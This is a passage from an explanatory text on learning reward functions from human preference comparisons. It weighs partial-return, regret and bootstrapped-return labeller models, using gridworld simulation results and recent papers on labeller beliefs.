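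Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labellers with wrong beliefs. An agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 200 while avoiding two cliff cells worth −200, and moved at random on some share of its steps. The labeller assumed a share that could be right or wrong and judged 100 random journeys accordingly. The table shows the agent's average return after training:

| Share of random moves the labeller assumed | True share 0 | True share 0.1 | True share 0.3 | True share 0.5 |
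|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, results were best when the labeller knew how often the agent moved at random. The exception was the agent that moved at random a tenth of the time, which did much better when the labeller assumed it made no random moves. Results also didn't get steadily worse as the labeller's belief moved further from the truth. For the agent that moved at random most often, results were worse when the labeller assumed a tenth of its moves were random than when the labeller assumed none were.

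In this grid, overestimating the agent's skill did less harm than underestimating it. Compared with a learner that had a correct belief, one that assumed a perfect agent lost about 0.4 points when the true share was 0.3 and 1.1 points when it was 0.5. A learner that assumed a clumsy agent when the agent was perfect lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points. This gives some support to the regret rule's assumption of ideal behaviour, but the result could easily change in a task with larger penalties for accidents or a smaller reward for reaching the goal.

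In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the regret rule. They argue that it doesn't really measure regret, because it scores each action as if the best possible agent would take over afterwards. Their version, like RePO's, uses the policy that produced the segment. Suppose a robot three steps from the goal takes one step forward. If it would then continue to the goal, its regret is 0 under both definitions. If it would then stand still, its regret is 8 under their definition but still 0 under the usual one.

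This version requires a record of which policy produced each segment. Developers usually have this, but a labeller who sees one short clip may not know how the agent would continue. Cho and colleagues concede that it is unclear how people evaluate segments. Their argument is therefore stronger as advice on using data from agents of mixed ability than as an account of human judgement.

### What each rule demands

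Partial return is the simplest rule to use because the learner doesn't need to know how the world works. If the rule is wrong, the harm ranges from almost none, when people judge by regret with correct beliefs, to the worst possible policy, when they judge by bootstrapped return. A designer who keeps this rule can reduce the risk with little effort by letting some segments run past the end of the task and including pairs that end in the same state. It also helps to prevent the reward from depending on features that only show how close the agent is to success.

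A learner that assumes people choose by regret needs less from the data, because choices without noise are enough to identify the best policies and pairs of equal length cause no special problem. But it needs more computation, because it has to work out the best behaviour again for each new guess at the reward, and both the learner and the labeller must understand the task correctly. Contrastive preference learning avoids the heavy computation, but it doesn't give the designer a reward function to use if the task changes.

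Bootstrapped return does best in the robustness table and tolerates false beliefs about the world, but the learner must estimate a value for every state as well as a reward. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the first state would let the rule cover the change in expected return too. The extra term would also allow for people who give the starting point half weight, but the learner would have even more to estimate.

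Making the learner more flexible doesn't help it tell reward from value unless the pairs it learns from contain segments that reach the same state by different routes. Comparisons of single chatbot answers can't provide such segments, because the state includes the conversation so far, so two different answers always lead to different states.

The belief-based model has a similar problem because the learner doesn't know which agent the labeller has in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers the more general case where a person gives feedback based on what they believe happened. It shows that a learner can infer the person's goals if it already knows how they form their beliefs. Even then, some ambiguity can remain, and it disappears only if the belief model meets a condition the paper calls completeness. For ordinary labellers, somebody would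 first have to measure what they believe.
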